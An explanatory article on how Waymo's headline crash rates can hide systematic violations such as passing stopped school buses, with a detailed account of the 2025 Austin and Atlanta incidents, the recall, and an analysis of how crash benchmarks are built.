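# Headline safety statistics that hide systematic rule violations

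## What a crash rate measures and what it leaves out

Companies that run self-driving cars usually report their safety as a crash rate, or crashes per mile driven. By that measure, Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo has a very good record. It counts 82% fewer injury crashes over 271 million miles than average human drivers would have had. Yet its cars have repeatedly driven past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. On 9 November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, opened an inquiry into whether the company's repair had failed, as Claims Journal reported in *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

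A fleet can break one traffic rule repeatedly while its crash rate hardly changes. Simple arithmetic is enough to see why, but it needs some background first.

### What drives the car

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does all the driving within its operational design domain, which is the set of places, times, roads and weather in which it is meant to drive. The industry grades automation from Level 0 to Level 5 on a scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body, and NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) reserves the term ADS for Level 3 and above. Cruise control and lane centring are at lower levels because a human has to keep paying attention. Waymo's cars are Level 4, which means that they do all the driving inside their operational design domain and the people in them are only passengers. Level 5, which would mean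 driving anywhere at any time, is not yet on the market, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026).

Most of the driving skill in such a system comes from training. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes large neural networks that take in data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), predict what other road users will do, and generate a path for the car. Instead of coding these behaviours line by line, Waymo trains the networks on recorded driving and in simulation, where it rewards good driving and penalises bad driving. The full networks are too big to run in a car, so the company trains smaller ones to reproduce their output and uses those on the road.

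Other parts of the driving system start from explicit human decisions. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate validation layer that checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws and can block a path that fails. Waymo describes this layer as AI-based too, so the line between learned and programmed parts is blurry. Engineers also build in particular features, and one that keeps the car from holding up buses contributed to the school bus violations. Some of Waymo's competitors rely increasingly on a single "end-to-end" network that turns sensor data into driving commands, an approach that a Waymo vice president criticises in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). With either approach, an evaluator has to look at what the cars do, because finding a line of code about school buses would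 not settle whether the cars stop for them.

All the cars in a fleet run the same software, except during a rollout. The company tests one release and copies it to every vehicle, so both test results and faults carry over from one car to the next. When Waymo notified the regulator of its school bus fault, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), it listed 3,067 affected vehicles and put the share with the defect at 100%. That put far more buses at risk than one human driver who misunderstands the school bus law, because any of those cars could come across a stopped bus. The corrected software reached all 3,067 vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025.

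### Crashes, violations and encounters

The *headline crash rate* is the number of crashes of a stated severity divided by miles driven, pooled over places, situations and software versions. For robotaxis, only *driverless miles* count, meaning miles with no human in the driver's seat, whether or not a passenger is aboard. Companies compare this rate with a *human benchmark*, the rate for human drivers in comparable conditions. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles through June 2026, against a benchmark of 3.77. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an outside study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, put Waymo's rate of crashes worth reporting to the police 68% below that of human drivers. The study could make this comparison only for Waymo, which publishes its mileage voluntarily, because no national rule requires companies to do so.

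NHTSA's definition of a crash requires a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A car that drives past a line of children without touching anything adds nothing to the crash count, but its miles are still included in the total used to calculate the crash rate.

A car commits a *violation* when it breaks a traffic rule, whether or not anyone is hurt or a police officer sees it. A *violation class* is a set of violations that share a rule and a situation. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent to Waymo in December 2025, NHTSA singled out the failure to stop and remain stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out (the stop arm is a hinged stop sign on the side of the bus). "Traffic violations" is too broad to be a class because it includes both failing to stop for a school bus and signaling a turn slightly late.

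An *encounter* is one occasion on which a given rule applied and the car could have broken it. A car that waits properly behind the bus has also had an encounter. Encounters without a violation are easy to forget, because nobody complains about them and no camera flags them, but unless we count them, we can't tell whether 20 violations came out of 25 encounters or 25,000. The *violation rate per encounter* is the number of violations divided by the number of encounters.

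A *systematic violation* is one that the system commits with high or repeatable probability whenever a certain situation arises. A car that passes one stopped bus in ten, month after month, has a systematic fault, and so does a car that passes every stopped bus, but the first car's fault is harder to catch in a test of five buses.

### Who can act on a violation

Three American agencies matter most here, and their powers differ a good deal.

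NHTSA, part of the Department of Transportation, writes the federal safety standards for vehicles, investigates possible defects and can require recalls. The Congressional Research Service points out that the standards are mostly written for vehicles with human drivers, and they cover only a small part of any vehicle. But every vehicle must also meet what NHTSA describes as a common performance standard, which is that it may not present an unreasonable risk to safety. The agency can therefore treat habitual law-breaking as a possible defect before anyone gets hurt, and it has done so. The form that opened its school bus investigation in October 2025, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists one incident, which the agency learned of from the media, and no crashes or injuries.

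A *recall* is a manufacturer's formal filing that its product has a safety defect. For an ADS, the remedy is usually a software update that doesn't require a trip to a garage. A *recall query* is NHTSA's investigation into whether an earlier recall fixed the defect, and the November 2026 inquiry is one example. The agency also collects crash data under its *Standing General Order*, which requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. Companies can be fined up to $27,874 a day for each failure to report. Under the order, NHTSA will also consider information about incidents without a crash, but companies don't have to report them.

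The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which is independent of the regulator, determines the probable cause of accidents and other significant events and issues recommendations, but it cannot order a recall or fine a carmaker. It too looks at violations in which nobody was hurt. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a non-crash incident the board is investigating, in which an empty Waymo car passed a bus that was picking up students in Austin, Texas, in January 2026.

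The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the permit a company needs to run driverless cars in the state. Since 1 July 2026, a police officer who sees an autonomous car commit an alleged traffic violation in California can issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer. Under the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), the company must forward that notice to the department within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer judged that the car's driving put people at risk. According to a statement in The Washington Times (2026), the department then investigates and may restrict, suspend or revoke the permit if the company cannot fix the problem. Each state regulates automated cars in its own way, so California's rules don't apply in Texas and Georgia, where the school districts that documented the Waymo violations are located.

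### An invented fleet

Suppose a fleet drives 100 million driverless miles and has 70 injury crashes, none of them near a school bus. Its headline rate is 70 ÷ 100 = 0.700 injury crashes per million miles, close to Waymo's real figure. The numbers that follow are also made up, to keep the arithmetic simple.

Over those miles the fleet encounters 2,000 stopped school buses, one every 50,000 miles. It illegally passes one in ten, committing 200 violations. If one illegal pass in 500 injures somebody, the expected number of extra injury crashes is 200 ÷ 500 = 0.4, and the headline rate becomes 70.4 ÷ 100 = 0.704.

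That is a rise of about half of one per cent. Against Waymo's human benchmark of 3.77, the fleet's advantage would fall from 81.4% to 81.3%, and a press release that rounds to whole numbers would report 81% either way. Yet the violations would be frequent. In October 2025 NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week. At that pace, the hypothetical fleet would cover its 100 million miles in 50 weeks and illegally pass an average of four school buses a week.

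Even a careful statistician could not detect the difference between 0.700 and 0.704 crashes per million miles, because chance alone moves the rate by far more than that. Waymo computes the uncertainty on its own crash rates with exact Poisson intervals, a standard method for counts of rare events. For 70 crashes in 100 million miles, the 95% interval runs from about 0.55 to 0.88. The fleet's 200 illegal passes in a year would add an average of 0.4 crashes, so there is about a 67% chance that they would add none and leave the crash record unchanged.

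The one-in-500 and one-in-ten figures are guesses, so the table gives the headline rate, in injury crashes per million miles, for some other values.

| Share of stopped buses passed | One pass in 500 injures someone | One pass in 50 injures someone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| One in ten | 0.704 | 0.740 |
| Every one | 0.740 | 1.100 |

In the middle column, a fleet that ignored the school bus law completely, passing all 2,000 buses, would still report 0.740, well within the range expected from chance. Only the figure in the bottom right corner, where the cars never stop and the passes are ten times as dangerous, stands out. By then the fleet has injured people in about 40 crashes at school buses, and the problem would be obvious without the statistic.

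### Why the rate barely moves

The calculation fits in one line. Let *N* be the number of encounters, *p* the share of them in which the car breaks the rule, *h* the chance that a violation injures someone, and *M* the miles driven, in millions. The violation class then adds

*N* × *p* × *h* ÷ *M*

to the headline rate. Here that is 2,000 × 0.1 × 0.002 ÷ 100 = 0.004. The quantity an evaluator wants to know is *p*, the car's actual behaviour at a stopped bus. Three things keep it from showing.

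The car encounters only 20 stopped buses per million miles, so its behavior around them is a tiny part of its driving, and the headline crash rate combines that part with everything else.

Most violations cause no crash. The children may be on the far side of the bus, or the car may detect them and brake. A crash count therefore leaves out 499 of every 500 violations, and how many it includes depends partly on luck.

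The third cause is that miles are the wrong unit of exposure, which means the opportunity for something to go wrong. Distance is a fair stand-in for exposure to some kinds of crash, because the further a car drives in traffic, the more chances other drivers have to run into the back of it. But a car can pass a stopped school bus only when it encounters one. Miles driven at night, in the summer holidays or downtown on a Sunday add almost no such chances, yet they all count in the denominator.

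This problem is separate from rarity and would remain even if someone counted the violations perfectly. Suppose the invented fleet doubles its driving to 200 million miles, with all of the new miles at night, the same crash rate as before and no school buses. It still passes 200 of 2,000 buses, but its violations per million miles fall from two to one, and its headline crash rate falls from 0.704 to 0.702. A child stepping off a bus in front of one of its cars still faces a one-in-ten chance that the car will not wait.

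## How Waymo's cars came to pass stopped school buses

Texas drivers must stop for any school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, whatever their lane or direction. A first offence costs between $500 and $1,250, according to the City of Austin's *Mobility Matters*. Austin's schools opened on 19 August 2025, and Waymo's next software release for its driverless cars was dated 20 August. The company deployed it broadly in mid-September, and from then on some of its cars slowed or stopped for school buses but drove on while the stop arm was still out. By the time Waymo published the cause in December, the Austin school district had 20 illegal passes on camera.

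### The Atlanta video

The case became public because of an incident in another city, Atlanta. On 22 September 2025 a driverless Waymo car there came out of a side street next to a school bus that was letting students off. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arm and crossing control arm out. The crossing control arm is a bar at the front bumper that makes children walk far enough ahead of the bus for the driver to see them. According to NHTSA, the car stopped at first, then turned right to clear the front corner of the bus, turned left across its front, and drove down the whole length of its left side. On the way it passed the crossing control arm, close to the students, and then the stop arm.

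A local television station aired video of the pass. Waymo said the car had approached from an angle where the lights and stop sign were not visible, and had driven around the bus slowly at a safe distance from the children (The Washington Times, 2025). The company also said that the bus was blocking a driveway its car was trying to leave, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. If the signals were out of view, the Atlanta car may have had a different problem from the one Waymo reported in December, in which a car yields to the bus and then leaves too early.

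On 17 October, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation (PE25013), the first stage of a defect investigation, covering an estimated 2,000 vehicles. The investigators had only one media report, but after speaking with Waymo and considering how far its cars drive, they judged that other similar incidents had very likely occurred.

Atlanta's public schools reported that Waymo cars passed stopped school buses six times between May and 11 November, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). In at least three of the six videos, a Waymo car crosses a double yellow line to get round the bus. The city's police mailed Waymo six notices of violation, which carry a $1,000 fine.

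### Nineteen passes in Austin

The Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) reviewed its bus videos because of the Atlanta case. Its bus drivers had reported nothing about Waymo, the district's assistant police chief, Travis Pickford, said in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. But the stop-arm cameras had recorded the passes.

By October the district had found 12 violations. On 29 October one of its lawyers asked Waymo to pay $2,100 in outstanding fines and to fix the problem at once. By 20 November the district had found 19 violations, all between the first day of school and 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*.

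In some of the videos, the car drives past the first stop arm, brakes abruptly beside the bus and then passes the second arm. In others, it stops, waits a few seconds and steers round the bus with the arm still out. KXAN, NewsNation's Austin affiliate, could see children in six of the videos it reviewed. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, said in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that the cars treat a school bus like a stop sign, and that some don't stop at all before they reach it. The comparison is a good one because a stop sign requires only a brief halt, not a wait for as long as a bus is loading.

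In one of the November passes, on South First Street, a Waymo car stopped while a student crossed in front of it, then pulled away before the student had crossed the other lane. Austin ISD's letter of 20 November to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), appears to describe the same pass and adds that the car continued through a crosswalk and an intersection where all the other vehicles had stopped.

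Waymo said that in these incidents its cars had "proceeded cautiously when no individuals were in the path of the vehicle." Both accounts of South First Street can be true, because the student had left the car's lane but was still in the road. But Texas law requires drivers to wait even when their own lane is clear. They must wait even if they can see no children, because a child may come out from behind the bus or turn back for a dropped bag.

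### Two features that worked badly together

Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, while they were analysing a rise in the rate at which the company's cars passed school buses. Its recall report to NHTSA traces the behaviour to two parts of the software. The older part keeps the cars from holding up priority vehicles, a group that includes public buses and school buses. The newer part arrived with the 20 August release, which changed the method for predicting what other road users are about to do. Together they produced the following sequence:

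1. A car comes up to a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out, and slows or stops.
2. While the car yields, the software predicts what the vehicles around it intend to do.
3. With the new prediction method, the software sometimes classifies the car as an obstruction to the bus, or to another priority vehicle.
4. The older feature then takes over, and the car drives on to get out of the way, although the bus is still showing its signals.

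The last step, moving out of the bus's way, is appropriate in ordinary traffic when a car is blocking a city bus that is pulling out. It is wrong next to a loading school bus, because the bus isn't leaving and the car is supposed to stay stopped.

According to Waymo, the older feature had been in the cars before August without causing this behaviour. The fault therefore came from the combination, and engineers who examined either part alone could easily have missed it. A test that checked only whether the car stops for a school bus could also have missed it, since a car with this fault may well stop. To catch the fault, the test would have to keep running until the bus pulled in its stop arm.

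The mechanism fits Hafezizadeh's stop-sign comparison well, but it fits less well with the cars that reached the bus without stopping. It also can't account for everything in the two districts' files, because Atlanta's count starts in May, three months before the release. Waymo tied 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, while Austin alone had 19 passes on video.

Waymo dates the first known event to 22 September, when one of its cars slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then proceeded before the stop arm had retracted. The company found this event through its own monitoring and received no citation for it. The Atlanta video has the same date, but the recall report doesn't name a city and NHTSA said the Atlanta car stopped, so these may be separate events.

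On 30 October, the day after the district's lawyer wrote, Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided to correct the behaviour with a hotfix, an update outside the normal release schedule. The committee also began analysing how much risk the behaviour posed. After validating the hotfix, the company installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November, so the last car received it eight weeks after the first known event.

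With the hotfix, the cars prioritise staying stopped for a school bus with its signals on over clearing the way for other vehicles. Going by that description, the software could still misjudge what a bus is about to do, but the misjudgement should no longer cause the car to move. Waymo included other, unlisted changes to the cars' behaviour around school buses in the same release, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell what effect each change had.

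### The district's request and Waymo's refusal

On 5 November, the day the rollout began, Waymo told the district in a letter that it had made "certain software updates" to improve performance around school buses. The district took the letter as an assurance that the problem was solved, but its cameras then recorded five more violations.

In its letter of 20 November, the district therefore wrote that the updates were "clearly not working as intended nor as quickly as required." The complaint about speed is better supported than the complaint that the updates did not work. All five passes happened by 14 November, three days before the rollout finished, so the cars involved may still have been running the old software. Confirming this would require the software version on each car during each pass, which the district could not know and which NHTSA later asked Waymo to supply.

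The letter also gave an average of 1.5 violations a week since the start of term, which hides a late increase. Fourteen of the 19 violations happened in the 11 weeks before Waymo's letter of 5 November, or about 1.3 a week, and five happened in the nine days after it, or nearly four a week. Numbers this small can cluster by chance, but a school official would have found no sign in them that the fix was working.

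Austin ISD demanded that Waymo stop running its cars from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. until it could guarantee they would obey the law. The district wanted an answer by the end of the day. Waymo wrote back asking to meet in person to deal with the problems behind the citations, and kept its cars on the road. Pickford said the company "disagreed with our risk assessment and declined that request." When KXAN put the same request to Waymo, the company replied that the updates had meaningfully improved its cars' performance.

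NHTSA took up the district's questions on 24 November. Tanya Topka, the director of its defect investigations office, emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped service during those hours or planned to, whether it had a software fix, and whether it would file a recall for that fix (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

A week later, on 1 December, a Waymo car passed an Austin school bus while students were boarding. The bus had been standing with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute, the district's police chief, Wayne Sneed, said in FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*. Waymo had finished updating its fleet two weeks earlier, so the incident showed that the update had not ended the violations, though not how often the updated cars would commit them.

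The district helped Waymo look for the remaining problem. In early December, Hafezizadeh offered the company a parking lot and seven school buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo brought two cars for a four-hour session. He told School Transportation News that the district recorded two or three more violations afterwards.

On 3 December NHTSA sent Waymo a formal request for information, due by 20 January 2026. Waymo could be fined up to about $139 million for a related series of daily failures to answer. The request covered more situations than Waymo's own diagnosis. Besides passes with the stop arm out, it included passes of a bus that was starting to extend the arm or finishing loading or unloading passengers. The agency asked for the date and software version for each incident, how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, and when remote assistance (advice from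 a human at a distance) could allow a car to proceed past one.

### The recall and the crash record

Waymo's Safety Board had already decided on 2 December to issue a recall, after reviewing information about the fault and about how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. The company was slow to announce this. Shepardson (2025), in *NHTSA Probing Reports of Waymos Illegally Passing School Buses 19 Times*, reported that week that Waymo had not explained in its statement why it had refused to halt service around Austin's schools or said whether it would issue a recall.

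In Good Morning America's *Waymo responds to safety concerns amid investigation* (2025), Vishay Nihalani, a product director at Waymo, said, "I don't think people should expect perfection." But he also said that "just operating safely isn't enough" and that the cars had to follow the rules of the road. This was a concession, because a company that judged its cars by crashes alone would have had no reason to treat the Austin passes as a failure.

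Waymo announced the recall late on Friday 5 December. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, began his statement with the crash record, saying the company was "incredibly proud" of having "12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers." He added that high standards also meant "recognizing when our behavior should be better." According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, Waymo also said that its November update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses and that it would not suspend service.

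Michigan Public's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* reports "twelve times fewer" crashes with pedestrian injuries, a reduction of about 92%, and gives Waymo's figure of 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries. Both figures could be right even if the cars fail to stop for school buses, because the overall crash rate is much the same whether or not they do.

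The company's other defence was that no collision had occurred. In the recall report, it concedes that driving past a stopped school bus may raise the risk of a collision, but adds that the car's sensors, which detect pedestrians, worked normally throughout. This is relevant, since a car that can detect a child and brake is less dangerous than one that can't detect her. Still, 19 passes without a collision are weak evidence of safety. Even if one pass in 50 injured somebody, which is the higher of the two rates in the table for the invented fleet, there would be a 68% chance of no injuries in 19 passes.

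Detecting a child may also not be enough to prevent a collision when the child appears at short range. In January 2026, a girl ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near her school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo said the car detected her immediately and braked from about 17 mph, but still hit her at just under 6 mph (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). She had minor injuries. No school bus seems to have been involved, but a bus can hide a child at least as well as an SUV.

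Waymo filed the recall report on 10 December 2025, and NHTSA made the recall public the next day. It covered 3,067 driving systems running software released on or after 20 August and before 5 November. Waymo owned every affected car and had finished updating them 23 days before filing, so the report's practical effect was to publicly document the fault and its remedy, which the regulator could later compare with how the cars behaved.

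The recall was Waymo's fourth since 2024. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, the earlier ones concerned collisions with barriers such as chains and gates, failures to avoid poles, and wrong predictions of how towed vehicles would move. This one was prompted by cars breaking a traffic law rather than by a collision.

Blad reported that on 19 December, nine days after the filing, an Austin bus camera recorded a Waymo car moving through an opposing lane as a child prepared to cross the street to a waiting bus. According to Claims Journal, more violations followed in January, and most of the incidents behind the recall query NHTSA opened in November 2026 happened after Waymo said the fix was complete.

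## Reading the published crash figures

Waymo's crash data has grown considerably since the company cited it alongside the school bus recall. In its September 2026 release, Waymo reported 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same 271.3 million miles, a difference of 841 crashes. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) used a different figure from the same release in its headline. To judge either percentage, a reader needs to know which crashes Waymo counted, over which miles, which human drivers it used for comparison, and how much dissimilar driving it combined into one number.

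### From the percentage back to the crashes

If 841 is 82% of the crashes human drivers would have had, the human total would be about 1,026 (841 ÷ 0.82). Waymo's cars then had about 185 (1,026 − 841).

The rates on the company's data page give nearly the same answer. Multiplying 0.67 and 3.77 crashes per million miles by 271.3 million miles gives 182 observed crashes and 1,023 expected. The difference comes from rounding. The page also gives the reduction to two decimal places (82.12%), which brings the counts to 183 and 1,024. The city rates also add up to 183 crashes: 58 in Los Angeles, 55 in San Francisco, 52 in Phoenix, 11 in Austin and 7 in Atlanta.

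The 183 crashes actually happened. The 1,024 is an estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had, and most of what is open to dispute is how Waymo calculated it.

A count of 183 is large enough for a fairly firm result. Its 95% Poisson interval runs from about 157 to 212, which puts the reduction between 79% and 85% if the benchmark is right. The 95% reduction in serious-injury crashes is much less certain. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes, which implies 58 expected and 3 observed, and the interval for three events puts the reduction anywhere from 85% to 99%. Waymo also needs a police report before it classes an injury as serious, and it marks the crash "unknown" if the report hasn't arrived by publication. One late report confirming a serious injury would raise the count of three by a third.

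### Which crashes go into the count

California's utilities commission, which regulates robotaxi rides there, counts any contact as a collision, however slight. By that standard, Waymo had 201 collisions in the state in the third quarter of 2026, or 6.0 per million miles, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). That is nine times the company's own rate for injury crashes. The two rates cover slightly different periods and places, but nearly all of the gap comes from the different definitions of a crash.

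Injury counts allow a fairer comparison than counts of all collisions because a person who scrapes a bumper may not report it, while a robotaxi company has had to report even very minor contact. Excluding collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 41% of those Waymo has reported to the federal regulator changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph.

Towing is a poor sign of a bad robotaxi crash, even though it looks objective. Companies tow a car that can't resume driving itself, even if the only damage is a broken sensor. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) examined every company's federal reports and found 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed, against 159 in which the other vehicle was. Damage can't explain the difference, since the automated car is usually standing still when another vehicle hits it.

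Waymo counts crashes regardless of who caused them. Of the 183 crashes, 88 were front-to-rear collisions. Waymo's advantage is only 48% for this type, compared with 96% for collisions between vehicles at intersections. Many of the front-to-rear collisions were probably not caused by the Waymo car. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault* describes 24 crashes in which another vehicle hit a stationary Waymo, 19 of them from behind. Counting crashes that Waymo didn't cause is fair because the human benchmark also includes crashes regardless of fault.

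Waymo's comparison also covers only crashes in which something touched the Waymo car. Suppose one of its cars passes a stopped school bus and an oncoming driver swerves into a pole to avoid the car. Waymo might have to report that crash to NHTSA as one it allegedly contributed to, but would leave it out of the 183. The company has a sound reason for this rule. Police databases don't list a vehicle that nothing touched, so the benchmark omits human drivers who cause a crash without being part of the collision. Still, the published rate can leave out harm from a violation even when the violation leads to a crash.

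### Miles, cars and passengers

Crash totals for a growing fleet are nearly useless without mileage. Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025. The increase made headlines, but *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) also reports that the rate fell from 57 crashes per million miles in 2023 to under six in 2026.

Crash rates for robotaxis and human drivers also have to count the same thing per mile. In 2022 American police recorded 5.9 million crashes, involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 *crashed vehicles* per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A robotaxi company counts each of its own cars that crashes, so its crash rate should be compared with 3.3. Using 1.9 would make the fleet look almost 80% worse relative to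 human drivers than it is. Waymo's comparison uses crashed vehicles on both sides.

A harder problem is that robotaxis often drive empty. Hubbard reports that 47.9% of Waymo's California miles in the third quarter of 2026 were driven without a rider. An empty robotaxi has no occupant who could get hurt, unlike a human-driven car, so the same collision is less likely to enter the injury count.

Jang measured how much empty cars lower the injury rate in driverless crashes. In a sample of driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024, mostly Waymo's, 28% injured someone, compared with 66% of human drivers' crashes. When the driverless car was occupied, the share was 44%. Empty cars therefore accounted for about 42% of the apparent gap in severity, although occupied cars may also drive different routes at different hours.

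Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, including pedestrians and people in other cars, and that airbags deploy whether or not a seat is occupied. The airbag argument is the stronger of the two, because crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle are also 82% below the benchmark, and empty seats can't explain that reduction.

### How Waymo builds its human benchmark

Waymo starts with police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways, then makes two adjustments that both tend to raise the human crash rate.

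One adjustment to the human crash rate accounts for location. Robotaxis go where riders want them, often in dense districts where everyone crashes more. Waymo divides each area into small cells and weights the human crash rate in each cell by the share of its own miles driven there. *Dynamic Benchmarks* (Chen, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024), a paper by Waymo's researchers, found that this raised the human rate by 10% to 47% in San Francisco, depending on the type of crash, and by 12% to 20% in the county that includes Phoenix. The adjustment is reasonable in principle, because without it a cautious driver in a busy city centre could look worse than a careless one in a quiet suburb.

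The other adjustment accounts for crashes not reported to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so dividing the police count by 0.68 gives the estimated total, which is 47% higher. Waymo adjusts only the figures for human drivers, because it has to report its own injury crashes.

Without the correction for unreported crashes, the benchmark falls from 3.77 to about 2.57, and Waymo's advantage shrinks from 82% to 74%. The corrected figure is probably nearer the truth, because some crashes do go unreported. But the 32% underreporting rate is a national estimate drawn from several sources. Waymo acknowledges that it can't easily give an uncertainty interval for the rate and that reporting may differ from city to city. The company doesn't apply this kind of correction to airbag deployments or serious injuries.

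Waymo can't yet adjust the published comparison for time of day, because the mileage data it uses are annual averages. In *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues used another source of mileage data to fill this gap. People crash more at night, especially at weekends, so a fleet that often drives late at night could look safer after this adjustment.

The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. That makes it suitable for assessing what happens on a city's roads when robotaxis replace average driving. But it is easier to beat than a benchmark of only sober, attentive drivers, and Waymo doesn't have the mileage data to publish a crash rate for those drivers.

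### The insurance institute's count

Waymo adds an estimate of the human crashes that went unreported. Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, instead removed the robotaxi crashes that an ordinary driver would never have reported.

The researchers began with 1,692 federal crash reports filed by all companies between July 2021 and December 2024. Many were duplicates, partly because Cruise, a former robotaxi company, and its owner General Motors each filed reports on the same incidents. Merging the duplicates left 977. The researchers then dropped 239 incidents that happened off public roads, involved a human driving, or weren't really crashes, such as a parking gate arm coming down on a car. They also dropped two whose descriptions were too incomplete to judge, which left 736.

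The three authors then read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or famous company name on it. At least two of them had to agree, and all three discussed the cases where they did not. They answered yes for 80 incidents, maybe for 79 and no for 577. As a check, they looked at whether police had been involved, and found that they had been in 68% of the yes cases, 42% of the maybe cases and 16% of the no cases.

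Including uncertain cases, there were 159 crashes. Of these, 89 involved Waymo cars, and 64 of those cars were driverless. Those 64 crashes occurred over 49.96 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas and years, excluding interstates and freeways. The reduction is 68%, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%. For injury crashes, the reduction was 81%, almost the same as Waymo's figure, but it is based on only 14 crashes.

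The study's own tables show how much its result depends on the hand-coding. Of the 736 incidents, 372 involved driverless Waymo cars. Counting all 372 gives 7.4 per million miles, which is 83% above the human rate. Counting only the definite yeses for the same cars and miles gives 25 crashes, or 0.50 per million miles, which is 88% below the human rate. Neither extreme is a fair comparison, and keeping the maybes worked against Waymo, but the published 68% still depends on how three people judged the raw data.

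Jang provides a rough outside check on that judgement. A language model applied written criteria to the same crashes and classed 26.8% as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with the institute's 21.6%. If Waymo's count of 64 crashes rose in the same proportion, its rate would be about 1.6 per million and the reduction would be 61%.

Both methods rely on crash descriptions written by the companies. Jang found 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle. Working from the text, the model identified only seven of them. Teoh and colleagues had people read the descriptions instead. They counted every crash with a recorded airbag deployment, regardless of the description, but depended on the companies' accounts for the rest. They also took the mileage from Waymo.

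The results by crash type show where the advantage lies and where the numbers run out.

| Type of crash | Driverless Waymo crashes | Rate against human drivers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo car hits a vehicle from behind | 2 | 91% lower | 63% to 98% lower |
| Another vehicle hits the Waymo car from behind | 13 | 40% lower | 65% lower to 3% higher |
| T-bone or angle | 23 | 61% lower | 41% to 74% lower |
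| Sideswipe | 9 | 77% lower | 55% to 88% lower |
| Only one vehicle involved | 4 | 85% lower | 60% to 94% lower |
| Pedestrian | 1 | 76% lower | 97% lower to 69% higher |
| Cyclist | 3 | 19% higher | 62% lower to 269% higher |

The cyclist row is not evidence of a problem, because three crashes are too few to draw a conclusion from. The pedestrian row is weak for the same reason. Waymo's newer data cover over five times the mileage and show 9 cyclist injury crashes where 65 were expected, and 7 pedestrian injury crashes where 93 were expected.

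Teoh and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their work. Companies had redacted at least part of nearly every description, and some descriptions entirely. Official mileage for Phoenix and San Francisco changed sharply in 2024, possibly because of an error, although the researchers found that this made little difference. Arizona's damage threshold for police reports is $300, compared with $1,000 in California and Texas, so the human rate in Phoenix includes some smaller crashes. The findings apply only to Waymo in the places it then served. Reading every description by hand will soon be impractical. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, said the data collection system isn't good enough for continuous monitoring of a large expansion.

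### San Francisco, and what pooling hides

The two analyses agree well overall but not city by city.

| City | Waymo: injury crashes, through June 2026 | IIHS: police-reportable crashes, 2021–2024 | Crashes behind the IIHS figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 71% lower | 76% lower | 31 |
| Los Angeles | 65% lower | 71% lower | 6 |
| San Francisco | 90% lower | 35% lower | 25 |
| Austin | 84% lower | 4% higher | 2 |
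| Atlanta | 87% lower | not covered | none |
| All | 82% lower | 68% lower | 64 |

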